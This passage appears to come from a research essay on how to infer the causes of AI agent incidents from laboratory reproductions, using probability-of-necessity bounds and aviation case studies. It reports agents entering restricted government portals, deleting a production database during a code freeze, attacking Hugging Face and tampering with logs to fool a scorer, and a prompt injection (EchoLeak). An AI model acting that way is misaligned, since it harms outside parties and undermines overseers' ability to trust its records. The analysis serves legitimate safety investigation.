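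The successful scenario doesn't identify the cause of the incident either. It contains many details the auditor invented, and the target may have responded to any of them. Other scenarios might have produced the same behaviour for other reasons. The auditor was looking for any scenario that would produce the behaviour, whereas OpenAI's agents acted under one particular set of conditions.

### Testing what the search found

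Suppose a search tries 300 different scenarios once each, and 3 produce the behaviour. Every scenario might have a 1% chance of producing it, or three scenarios might produce it every time and the rest never. To find out, researchers can run one of the successful scenarios another 30 times. If its chance is 1%, there is a 74% chance that none of the 30 runs will show the behaviour, whereas if it produces the behaviour every time, all 30 will.

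To measure how often a behaviour recurs after a long search has found it, researchers first have to fix the system prompt, the task, the files and the rules for simulating tool outputs. A program or a model with neutral instructions should then simulate those outputs, because an auditor still instructed to bring out the behaviour would continue the search in every new run. The researchers should also set the number of runs in advance, exclude the run that led them to the scenario, and report how many attempts the search took.

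To test a cause, researchers need a matched control. Suppose they suspect a note from another agent, and the behaviour occurs in 9 of 30 fresh runs with the note and in none of 30 with a neutral note. Chance alone would produce such a split only about once in 1,000 experiments, so the note very probably matters in this scenario. The 30% rate would probably still be much higher than the rate in ordinary use, because the researchers chose a scenario that had already produced the behaviour.

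## When does a laboratory cause explain an event that has already happened?

An experiment can show that a factor raises the harm rate. To explain one incident, an investigator also has to know whether the harm would have happened without the factor. In the invented office case, a misleading folder name raised the deletion rate from 20% to 60%, but the real deletion might have happened anyway.

### The probability of necessity

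Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first published in 2000, work with a quantity that Pearl had defined a year earlier, the probability of necessity (PN). It is the chance that the harm would not have occurred without the factor, given that the factor was present and the harm did occur:

PN = P(no harm if the factor had been absent | factor present and harm occurred)

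Nobody can observe this directly, because no single run both has the factor and lacks it. But the harm rates limit what it can be. In 100 office runs with the misleading name, 60 end in a deletion. With an honest name, 20 would. At most 20 of the 60 deletions would therefore have happened anyway, so at least 40 of them needed the misleading name, and PN is at least 40/60, or 67%. If p₁ is the harm rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it:

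PN ≥ (p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁

Courts have often used a version of this rule. If an exposure more than doubles the risk of a disease, the bound is above 50%, so the exposure is more likely than not to have been necessary for the disease.

The bound assumes exogeneity, which means the runs with the factor would have had the same harm rates as the other runs if both had been treated alike. This holds in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides which runs get the factor. An exact figure also requires monotonicity, which means the factor never prevents harm that would have occurred without it. A misleading name could break this assumption, because an agent looking for old reports might delete a folder named "department-reports" but ignore the same folder if it were named "temp". More than 40 of the 60 deletions could then have depended on the misleading name, and PN could be anywhere from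 67% to 100%.

An agent's choices are also partly random. If the randomness in the two versions were independent, PN would be 80%, because a run with the honest name is harmless 80% of the time regardless of what happens in the other version.

These figures describe a class of events. In the office case, the log showed that the agent hadn't read any folder names, so PN for that deletion is zero. The 67% bound was reasonable for someone who knew only that the name was misleading and the folder was gone, but anyone who has the log should use it instead. Knowing only part of the causal structure can also narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) describes.

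### The Medicare rebuild

Australia began an investigation in September 2026 because one of OpenAI's agents had entered the government's health portals, including one for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In the rebuild by Wang and colleagues, the harm is entering a portal's restricted area with the browser's saved sign-in. Five models did so in 14 of 15 incident sessions and in none of 30 control sessions.

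Taken at face value, p₀ is zero and PN is 100%. But 30 harmless sessions are compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%, by the Wilson bound. In that case:

PN ≥ 1 − 0.11/0.93 ≈ 0.88

The incident rate is also uncertain. By the same method, it could be as low as 70%, which would reduce the bound to about 0.84.

The controls may also be less informative than their number suggests. There were apparently two, each run three times on each of five models, for 15 sessions per control. In 73 of the 106 rebuilds that have a control, one of the controls removes both the hazard and the cue, which is the part of the scenario that makes the harmful action attractive. If that is true here, only 15 sessions isolate the hazard, the control rate could be 20%, and PN could be as low as 0.78.

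A larger set of runs suggests that the hazard was necessary in the rebuild. Wang and colleagues reran a "statistics portal" scenario, apparently the same one, with GPT-5.6-luna. Harm occurred in 21 of 30 incident sessions and in none of 60 controls. The harm rate is lower than in the main runs, but the extra controls raise the bound to about 0.91.

A high PN is partly a result of the method. Wang and colleagues require a control in which no action can cause the harm. In a rebuild that meets this condition, p₀ is zero and PN is 100%, whether harm occurs in 14 of 15 incident sessions or in only 1. Tian and Pearl's probability of sufficiency distinguishes these cases. It is the chance that adding the factor to a harmless run without it would have produced harm. Under exogeneity and monotonicity, it equals (p₁ − p₀)/(1 − p₀), which is 93% for 14 harmful sessions and 7% for one. In the Medicare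 rebuild, the 93% is more interesting than the 100% PN because it means that these agents nearly always went in when they could.

All of these numbers come from five models tested in one simulated portal. Wang and colleagues' paper describes the real event in a single sentence, which doesn't name the model or explain how the agent got in. If the agent got in without a saved sign-in, the laboratory's PN doesn't apply to the event, because PN assumes that the factor was present.

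### What an experiment can miss about the real cases

Even a perfect experiment on the right population can give a misleading probability of necessity (PN) when the people or companies exposed to a factor differ from the rest. Tian and Pearl show this with an invented lawsuit over Mr. A, who died after choosing to take a drug.

| | Deaths per 1,000 with the drug | Deaths per 1,000 without it |
|---|---|---|
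| Randomised trial | 16 | 14 |
| People who chose for themselves | 2 | 28 |

From the trial alone, PN appears to be at least 1 − 14/16, or 12.5%, and the manufacturer seems likely to win. Adding data on 2,000 people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug raises PN to 100%. Based on the trial, 28 of them would have died if nobody had taken the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it account for all of these, so the two users who died would have lived without it. The trial was a poor guide to the people who took the drug because terminally ill patients avoided it.

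In general, where both kinds of data exist:

PN ≥ [P(harm) − P(harm if nobody had the factor)] / P(factor and harm)

For Mr. A, this is (0.015 − 0.014)/0.001 = 1. Tian and Pearl also show that without exogeneity, experimental data alone put no limit on PN.

The same problem can arise with agents. Companies that leave a saved sign-in in an agent's browser may also give it vaguer tasks or check its work less often. An experimenter who adds the sign-in to an otherwise ordinary setup measures its effect in that setup, which may be larger or smaller than its effect in those companies. To apply the combined formula, researchers would need to know how often harm occurs in real use with and without the factor. Developers and their customers could work this out from their logs, but incident reports rarely include such figures.

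### Carrying an effect from the laboratory to the field

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may transfer an experimental effect to a population that they can only observe. They call this transportability. In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect at each age, and the population of New York is older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, researchers can reweight the Los Angeles results by New York's ages:

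P\*(outcome | do(treatment)) = Σ P(outcome | do(treatment), z) × P\*(z)

Here z is an age group, Σ sums over all the groups, and the star marks New York. For an agent, the outcome is harm, the treatment is the hazard, and z could be session length or whether there is a deadline.

Reweighting can go wrong if z only stands in for something else. Suppose the researchers know people's language skills but not their ages. New Yorkers may have better skills because they are older, or because they learn the language at a younger age. In the first case the age difference may change the treatment's effect, while in the second the researchers should not reweight the results. The skill figures can be identical in both cases, so the researchers have to know why the cities differ. Similarly, a company's sessions may be longer because its tasks are harder or because its software returns search results in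 small pages. Perhaps only the harder tasks make an agent more likely to take a forbidden shortcut.

Pearl and Bareinboim therefore draw a causal diagram and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two settings. If all of them might differ, nothing transfers. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ, and agent incidents have examples of each:

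| What differs | Example | Can reweighting correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| How common a condition is | More of the company's sessions have a deadline | Yes, if someone has counted them |
| How strongly a condition matters | A deadline affects the incident's model more than the tested one | Only after tests on the incident's model |
| Which causal routes exist | The real product asks a person to approve each deletion | No, the laboratory lacks a step that the product has |

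The model is the mechanism that turns a history into an action. If researchers substitute another model, any of its responses may differ from the original's, and counting deadlines or measuring session lengths cannot correct for that. The main advantage of UK AISI's restarts is that they used the model from the incident.

Simulation awareness needs different weights because the hazard may cause it. An agent that finds an unguarded password, for example, might suspect that it is being tested. The researchers need to know how often agents become suspicious in real runs that contain the hazard, not in all real runs. They also have to assume that nothing else makes agents more suspicious and also changes how likely they are to do harm. This is a strong assumption, because planning an attack may do both.

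### When the incident's conditions are unknown

Suppose that a company's support agent sends a refund to the wrong customer. The report blames the customer database, in which two people have the same name. A laboratory tests the company's own model and finds that the duplicate name matters mainly after a compaction, because the summary keeps the customer's name but drops the account number. These are the invented results:

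| Session | Wrong refunds with a duplicate name | Wrong refunds with unique names | PN is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not compacted | 10% | 8% | 20% |
| Compacted | 60% | 6% | 90% |

The company didn't record which sessions went through a compaction. If 20% of them did, the reweighted harm rate is 20% with a duplicate name (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60%) and 7.6% with unique names. PN is then at least 62%. These figures assume that the company's sessions respond as the laboratory sessions did and that duplicate names are equally common in sessions with and without a compaction.

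If the engineers can only say that compaction occurs in between 5% and 30% of sessions, the bound lies between 37% and 70%. If they have no idea how often it occurs, the bound lies between 20% and 90%. The investigators should publish the range, because a single figure would hide a guess about the company's sessions. Running the laboratory experiment another thousand times wouldn't narrow the range.

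The wrong refund is evidence that the session was compacted, because compacted sessions go wrong much more often. If 20% of sessions are compacted, they account for 60% of the wrong refunds. The 62% bound already includes this evidence. A single log line recording whether the session was compacted could be much more informative, because we would then know whether the relevant bound was 20% or 90%.

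### The extrapolator's circle

To apply the laboratory result, the investigators need to know that the real agent went wrong in the same way. But if they already know that it lost the account number, searched by name and chose the wrong person, they hardly need the laboratory. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle. Researchers may need to know so much about the system they want to explain that they could have found the cause without the experiment. Trott argues in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that many problems in research on language models are also about the limits of extrapolation.

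Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the whole mechanism in the system they can experiment on, then compare it with the target only at downstream bottlenecks, late stages that any effect has to pass through. Khosrowi describes Steel's example of aflatoxin B1, a mould toxin that causes cancer in several animal species. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same cancer. The toxin's effect in animals varied with their metabolism, so researchers could not settle the question for humans by studying a single animal species. Steel's method lets them compare the late stages in animals and humans without tracing every earlier step in people.

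Khosrowi doubts that the method works well for predicting the effects of a new policy, because nobody has yet observed the policy or its effects in the target population. Investigators of an incident are in a better position because the suspected cause and the harm have both occurred, so they can look for traces of the steps between them.

An agent's model receives information about the world only through its history, so a planted instruction that never entered the history can't have changed the model's decision. A hazard that makes an ordinary action destructive, such as Replit's shared database, doesn't have to pass through the history, but it leaves traces in configuration files and database logs.

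In the refund case, the investigators could check where the account number in the final refund command came from without seeing the system prompt or the first two hours of the conversation. If the number came from a search by name that returned two people, the incident shared a late stage with the laboratory runs. If the customer typed the number, the duplicate name wasn't the cause.

When there is no log, details of the damage may help identify the cause. In *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case*, Yafeng Wang (2026) proposes treating specific features of an outcome as evidence for or against a suspected cause. In the office case, the deleted folders were the five largest on the drive. This would be a strange coincidence if the agent had chosen them by name, but it is what a script that sorts by size would produce.

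Experiments remain useful even when the record is complete. *OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes a stock-trading system whose code AI agents help to write. The system's developers at one point changed how it looks up the experiment behind each prediction. Better records would show them which version had produced a particular recommendation, but not whether the other version would have avoided a loss. Similarly, a full log of the refund session would show that the agent had searched by name, but not whether it would have found the right customer if the names had been unique. Experiments can estimate that, and investigators need only part of the record to know which experimental results apply.

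### Joint and backup causes

Harm often happens only when several things go wrong together. Preventing any one of them would have prevented the harm, so each can have a probability of necessity (PN) of 100%. These probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, and they can't be used to divide the blame. For example, an agent that breaks into an outside system needs both a way out of its sandbox and a willingness to use it, so a security team that blames the way out and an alignment team that blames the model can both be right.

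Wang and colleagues edited single steps in 208 harmful sessions and found "several causes" in 62. That number is probably too high, because they count a session if two or more edits reduced the harm enough, and in 53 sessions the same warning worked in both places they tried it. However, their results for the separate causes overlap so much that at least 30 sessions must have had two different ones.

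A backup cause creates the opposite problem, because the harm would have occurred anyway. Suppose an agent deletes a live database that has a misleading label, and an outdated manual also includes an instruction to delete it. The table gives invented harm rates for two versions of this case.

| What the agent sees | Harm rate if it needs both | Harm rate if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Manual and label | 90% | 90% |
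| Only the manual | 4% | 88% |
| Only the label | 5% | 87% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |

If the agent needs both the manual and the label to cause harm, removing the manual reduces the harm rate from 90% to 5%, and the probability that the manual was necessary (PN) is at least 94%. If either is enough, removing the manual reduces the rate only to 87%, and the lower bound on PN falls to 3%. Removing only the label has almost the same effect. In the second case, a laboratory that removed each one separately from the full incident would see little change and might conclude that neither was a cause, although removing both would prevent nearly all the harm.

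Something like this may have happened in UK AISI's restarts. Mythos 5 continued its attack after the researchers removed several details it had cited as signs of a simulation. Those details may never have mattered, or the remaining ones may have been enough. The Hugging Face attack is a larger example. About 700 agents took part, so removing any one would probably have changed little. The probability of necessity (PN) for each agent is therefore close to zero, even though together they carried out the attack.

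A low PN is still useful for prevention, since it tells the company that fixing the manual alone won't help, but it doesn't identify what led to the deletion that occurred. Tian and Pearl accept that PN is too crude for cases with several stages, where the definition has to include the process between cause and effect. Researchers can find backup causes by testing all four combinations in the table. To learn which one operated in the incident, they need the record, for example to see whether the agent had opened the manual before it deleted the database.

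### Safety factors

To allow for the gap between laboratory and field, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest multiplying a simulation's failure rate p by a safety factor n to estimate the rate in real use. They recommend a small factor for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger one for a complex setting.

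Multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor is sensible for a company deciding whether to release an agent. If 2% of simulated runs fail and the simulation leaves out long sessions, it is safer to plan for 10% than for 2%. But Reid and colleagues don't say how to choose the factor, and even a factor of ten would not have corrected OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking, which was too low by a factor of 21. Multiplying also does nothing when the simulated rate is zero, which is when false reassurance is most likely. The upper end of a confidence interval is a better starting point in that case. At high rates, multiplying can give an impossible result, as when a factor of five turns 30% into 150%.

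The factor can't help to explain an incident, because it cancels out. If the laboratory understates both harm rates by the same factor:

PN ≥ 1 − (n × p₀)/(n × p₁) = 1 − p₀/p₁

Multiplying only the rate measured with the hazard present would be worse. In the office case, multiplying that rate by 1.5 would raise it from 60% to 90% and the bound on PN from 67% to 78%, without any new evidence that the folder's name mattered.

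## What standards should a reproduction meet before it is cited as an explanation?

Researchers have no agreed standard for when a reproduction is good enough to explain an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found no consensus even on what incident reports are for. Some authorities may want enough detail for a causal analysis, while others may only want to know which events to investigate. The standards proposed here therefore draw on published methods, the weaknesses of the 2026 reproductions, and the practice of accident investigators.

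### One standard for each claim

The example in the table is again the invented support agent that refunds the wrong customer because two customers have the same name. Each standard adds to the ones above it.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What a researcher could then write |
|---|---|---|
| A model can do this | A harmful run that nobody prompted, a scoring rule fixed in advance, and a count of how often the model suspected a simulation or test | "With simulated tools, the company's model refunded the wrong customer in 30 of 50 runs." |
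| A factor raises the harm rate in the laboratory | A control for each proposed cause, enough runs, and rival explanations named beforehand | "In our simulation, wrong refunds rose from 3 of 50 runs to 30 of 50 when two customers shared a name." |
| The factor would do so under the incident's conditions | The original model and settings where possible, a list of differences, an independent rebuild, and a range for whatever is unknown | "In the company's real sessions, we estimate that a duplicate name adds 5 to 18 percentage points to the rate of wrong refunds." |
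| The factor caused this incident | Records showing that the factor was present, that the agent went through the same steps as in the laboratory, and that rival explanations don't fit | "The log shows that the agent lost the account number, searched by name and chose the wrong customer. The duplicate name probably caused this refund." |

The estimate of 5 to 18 points is a range because the company knows only that between 5% and 30% of its sessions go through a compaction.

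Some of these requirements come from published proposals, and others are additions.

| Requirement | Origin |
|---|---|
| Check the incident's facts against primary records | Wang and colleagues |
| Have a fixed rule decide whether harm occurred | Wang and colleagues, who use code for this |
| Include a matched control | Wang and colleagues for the blamed hazard; a separate control for every proposed cause is an addition |
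| Record the exact model version and settings | Ezell and colleagues |
| Measure simulation and evaluation awareness | UK AISI's practice, made a requirement here |
| Have someone else rebuild the incident | Wang and colleagues did this for 11 incidents; making it a requirement is an addition |
| Compare intermediate steps with the log | Adapted from Steel's comparative process tracing |
| Name rival explanations before the runs | Addition, borrowed from ordinary experimental practice |
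| Choose the number of runs to suit the expected effect | Addition, borrowed from ordinary experimental practice |
| List matched, changed and unknown conditions | Addition, based on the validity conditions in ROGUE-AI |
| Test whether removing the cause works in the real system | Addition |

### Evidence from the laboratory

Researchers should choose the scoring rule before they see any results, because otherwise they could pick whichever rule gives the rate they want. In the spreadsheet environment, for example, GLM 5.2's rate of misbehaviour was 100% or 11%, depending on what counted as misbehaviour.

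The number of runs should depend on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each condition needs roughly:

n ≈ 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₁ is the expected harm rate with the factor and p₀ the rate without it. Sixteen runs per condition are enough to detect a rise from 20% to 60%, though Fisher's exact test needs a few more. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% takes about 230 runs per condition. With only fifteen, researchers would usually miss this smaller rise and might wrongly dismiss a factor that matters.

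Testing many possible causes raises the risk of a false alarm. If researchers test ten factors that have no effect, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they have about a 40% chance of wrongly identifying at least one as a cause. They should therefore write down each explanation and what it predicts before the runs, and report every test.

Incident reports often name several causes. When Wang and colleagues label an incident, they choose the cause closest to the agent's decision. That keeps a catalogue consistent, but explaining an incident also requires testing the other causes.

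Researchers should report how often the model suspects its surroundings are fake, separately for each condition. If it says so in 40% of runs with the hazard and 10% of runs without it, part of the hazard's apparent effect may come from that suspicion.

### From the laboratory to the incident

A list of conditions shows how far a laboratory result is from the event. This is how it might look for the Replit rebuild by Wang and colleagues:

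| Condition | Incident | Rebuild | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | Shared by testing and production | The same | Matched |
| Code freeze | In force, with repeated warnings from the user | In force, stated in the system prompt | Partly matched |
| Model | Apparently Claude Sonnet 4 | Five other models | Changed |
| Destructive step | A command that pushed changes to the database, by the agent's account | Running the tests | Changed |
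| Length | Nine days of work | One short session | Changed |
| Replit's system prompt and tools | Not published | Neutral substitutes | Unknown |

Because the rebuild differs from the original incident in so many ways, it supports only a claim about what current models do when tests share a production database, not one about why Lemkin lost his data.

Researchers can narrow some of these gaps. If the original model is no longer available, they can test several models from the same period and report how much the results vary. If a condition is unknown, they can test several plausible versions of it. They should also have a second team work from the same records without seeing the first build, since the blind rebuilds in ROGUE-AI often did not match the originals.

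Reports themselves need checking before anyone builds from them, since Wang and colleagues could confirm only 168 of their 253 incidents as recorded.

The company can then test the cause in its own system. In the refund case, it could make compaction summaries keep account numbers in a random half of its sessions. Wrong refunds may be too rare to count, but the company can count an earlier, more common step, such as the agent picking a customer by name alone. If that step is much rarer in those sessions than in the rest, the laboratory effect probably holds in real use.

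This test concerns future sessions, so it can't show what happened in the session that went wrong. It is also informative only if the change targets the proposed cause, because a ban on all refunds, for example, would prevent wrong refunds whatever caused them.

### British Airways Flight 38

Air accident investigators regularly have to use experiments to explain a single event. On 17 January 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 from Beijing lost power in both engines just before landing at Heathrow and touched down 330 metres short of the runway. Everyone survived. In the official investigation report, *Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport*, Sleight and Carter (2010) concluded that ice had probably come loose inside the fuel pipes and blocked the heat exchangers, where hot engine oil warms the fuel. No blockage remained by the time anyone examined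 the aircraft.

The recorded flight data narrowed the search before the icing tests became relevant. The fuel valves had opened fully, which should have let through more than 38,000 pounds of fuel an hour, but the engines were getting only 5,000 to 6,000, so something was restricting the flow. The high-pressure fuel pumps had fresh damage of the kind caused by low inlet pressure, but the pumps in the fuel tanks had given no low-pressure warning, so the restriction had to be between the two sets of pumps.

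One rival explanation was air in the fuel. The investigators ruled it out because when engineers injected air in a test, pressure and fuel flow fluctuated far more than in the flight data, and the valve didn't open fully.

The order of events gave them another clue. Both engines had accelerated normally three times during the approach and failed on the fourth attempt. The engine tests suggested that a blockage already present at the heat exchanger would have cut the power earlier, most likely on the first attempt. Two possibilities remained:

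- Ice reached the heat exchanger suddenly, around the time of the fourth acceleration.
- A restriction had existed for longer, but at least 25 feet further upstream, so the engine could use the fuel beyond it for a while.

A test engine with a restriction 25 to 45 feet upstream behaved much as the real engines had, with three normal accelerations and a failure on the fourth. If the investigators had stopped at this match, they could have blamed the wrong part of the aircraft. In the icing tests, only the heat exchanger and the screens at the tank pumps collected enough ice to restrict the flow. Blocked screens set off the low-pressure warning, which had not gone off during the flight.

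Sleight and Carter also checked whether their test equipment had caused any of the results. Ice blocked the pump screens in six tests, and they attributed this to the way the engineers had added water. In another test, a large ball of ice formed on a steel pipe coupling that the aircraft doesn't have. It didn't form again with the correct coupling, but ice formed so unpredictably that the investigators wouldn't say the steel coupling had caused it.

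The tests never fully recreated the accident. In some early tests, engineers added water at about 100 times the concentration used in certification. Later tests with ordinary concentrations showed that ice could build up in the pipes, come loose and restrict the flow through a hot heat exchanger, though the restriction was less severe than on the flight. The investigators warned that ice made in a laboratory might behave differently from ice formed in the air.

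Evidence from other flights also helped. Among 35,000 flights of Boeing 777s with engines from the same manufacturer, only this one combined such low fuel flow during the cruise with such high flow and cold fuel on the approach. In November 2008, another 777 lost power in one engine with its fuel at the same temperature, −22°C. But about 0.3% of flights shared that second flight's combination of temperatures and fuel flows, and the investigators couldn't fully explain why the others were unaffected.

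The investigators matched the wording of their conclusion to the strength of the evidence for each engine. In the right engine, a recorded drop in oil pressure was consistent with a blocked heat exchanger, and they "determined" that the restriction was there. The left engine failed seven seconds later, and the recording ended too soon to show a similar drop. For that engine they wrote "most likely", even though two separate causes within seven seconds would have been a remarkable coincidence.

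If a log shows an agent's searches but not what it read in the preceding hour, researchers can state the searches as fact and their cause as a probability. They don't need a perfect reproduction when the record already establishes most of the steps.

### Toyota and the induced fault

The dispute over Toyota cars that drivers said had accelerated by themselves shows what happens when that record is missing. In 2010, David Gilbert, a professor of automotive technology, told the US Congress that he had created an electrical fault in a Toyota's accelerator-pedal circuit. The engine raced, and the car's computer stored no error code. Toyota's consultants replied that he had rewired the car in a way unlikely to occur on the road, and that they could get similar results with other manufacturers' cars.

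Gilbert had shown that the car's fault detection could miss such a fault. To explain a crash, someone also had to show that the fault had occurred in the car that crashed. This was difficult because the fault left no error code, so the car's computer would look the same either way. Investigators needed some other trace, such as damage to the wiring. NASA engineers who studied the electronics for the US road safety regulator reported in 2011 that they had found no electronic fault that accounted for the dangerous cases, but that this didn't prove the system was free of such faults.

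If researchers propose that a quirk of training caused an agent's attack, the log may look the same whether they are right or wrong. They then need evidence from outside the log, such as copies of the model saved before and after that part of its training.

### The records that make an explanation possible

Ezell and colleagues work out which records would reveal each of their three kinds of cause: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. They divide cognitive errors into failures to notice something, to understand it, to choose well and to carry out the choice. These categories describe faults in what an agent does without assuming that it thinks as a person does.

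They recommend that developers and deployers put some information in the incident report and keep the more sensitive part for investigators who ask.

| Kind of record | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts that bear on the incident | Every input and output of the model and the software around it, with times and anonymised identifiers |
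| The system | Exact model and system version, temperature and random seed, links to public documentation | Training information, a log of changes, and secure access to the same version |
| Tools | Version, purpose, and what the agent could do with them | Calls attempted, results, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

A reproduction depends heavily on the state of the agent's tools. A log may record that an agent deleted a folder, but researchers also need to know what else was on the drive to reconstruct the choice the agent faced.

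Reasoning traces can help separate explanations that fit the same observed behaviour, although even a full trace wouldn't be conclusive. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts don't show whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two explanations would need different controls.

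A log of changes matters because causes can combine. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company said that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. An experimenter who tested each change alone might have concluded that none of them was responsible.

Logs are most useful when the agent can't alter them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs as part of their effort to fool the scorer. Investigators should check an agent's logs against records held elsewhere, such as those kept by the service the agent attacked.

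### What outside investigators can see

Companies often delete the records that an investigation would need. When Ezell and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI could arrange to have nothing stored. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period, extend that period when an investigation is likely, and keep logs longer when agents do risky work.

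Keeping logs longer only for sessions that a monitor flags would miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a finding by Yan and colleagues that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. A customer who notices the damage after six weeks may find that the log has been deleted.

Logs can contain medical questions, passwords and company secrets, so privacy is a good reason to limit storage and access. Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even in pseudonymised data. But redaction can change an experiment. In Anthropic's reruns of its internal research model, replacing a real company's name changed the result, so an outside team that received only the redacted version would have been misled. If names must stay private, the company could run both versions internally and publish both rates.

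Security also limits what investigators and companies can share. Investigators shouldn't publish a working method for breaking into someone's systems, and a company may have good reason to withhold a model that has attacked outsiders. An independent team can still supply an experiment for the company to run in isolation, with the scoring and the number of runs fixed in advance. If that is impossible, researchers should say that they tested a substitute and avoid claims about the original model's tendencies.

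The investigation by Wijk and colleagues shows what outsiders can learn when a company gives them access. They used the transcripts to challenge the early account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They also stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, which readers of any such report need to know. But they had little time to check their findings and no access to the main model. The stated scope covers 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the training runs in May in which the behaviour first appeared. Their report is therefore much better evidence about what the agents were trying to do than about how training had shaped them.

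METR has since called for independent investigations that go further. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts.

### Acting before the cause is known

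Strict standards seem likely to cause delays. A company can't leave a dangerous agent running for months while researchers argue about a control, and regulators don't allow it that long to report. Sidhu and colleagues list the EU's deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days otherwise. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

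But a precaution needs less evidence than an explanation. Suppose a fix costs C, and would prevent losses of L if the suspected cause is real. If p is the probability that it is real, the fix is worth making when:

p > C / L

In the refund case, suppose wrong refunds would cost $50,000 over the next year. Making the agent confirm account numbers costs $2,000, so it is worthwhile if there is more than a 4% chance that lost account numbers are the problem. A $30,000 redesign would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 60%. A reproduction that shows only that the failure can happen may justify the confirmation step but not the redesign.

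Flight 38 followed this pattern. Breaking Travel News' *Ice is likely cause of BA crash* quotes the interim finding that the restriction was "most probably due to ice within the fuel feed system". In their interim report of September 2008, the investigators recommended temporary measures for 777s with the same engines, and Boeing changed its operating procedures in response. In March 2009, the investigators asked Boeing and Rolls-Royce to develop design changes. The final report came out in February 2010, almost 17 months after the first recommendations.

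The European Commission's reporting template allows for the same order. According to Sidhu and colleagues, reporters initially give only the likely cause and leave the definitive root cause for the final report. The researchers warn that open-ended early questions may get uninformative answers unless a formal investigation follows.

Acting early can also destroy evidence. OpenAI, for example, erased the agents' messages when it replaced its package server. A company should save the logs, the state of the tools and the old version of the system before it changes anything, unless waiting would put people at risk.

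The early statement should also keep the precaution separate from the explanation. A company could write, "We have blocked this route because tests show that an agent can misuse it. We don't yet know why ours did." Anthropic went further in July 2026 and made a claim about what its models had believed, which it later withdrew. Closing the accidental internet connection would have been the right precaution whatever the models believed.
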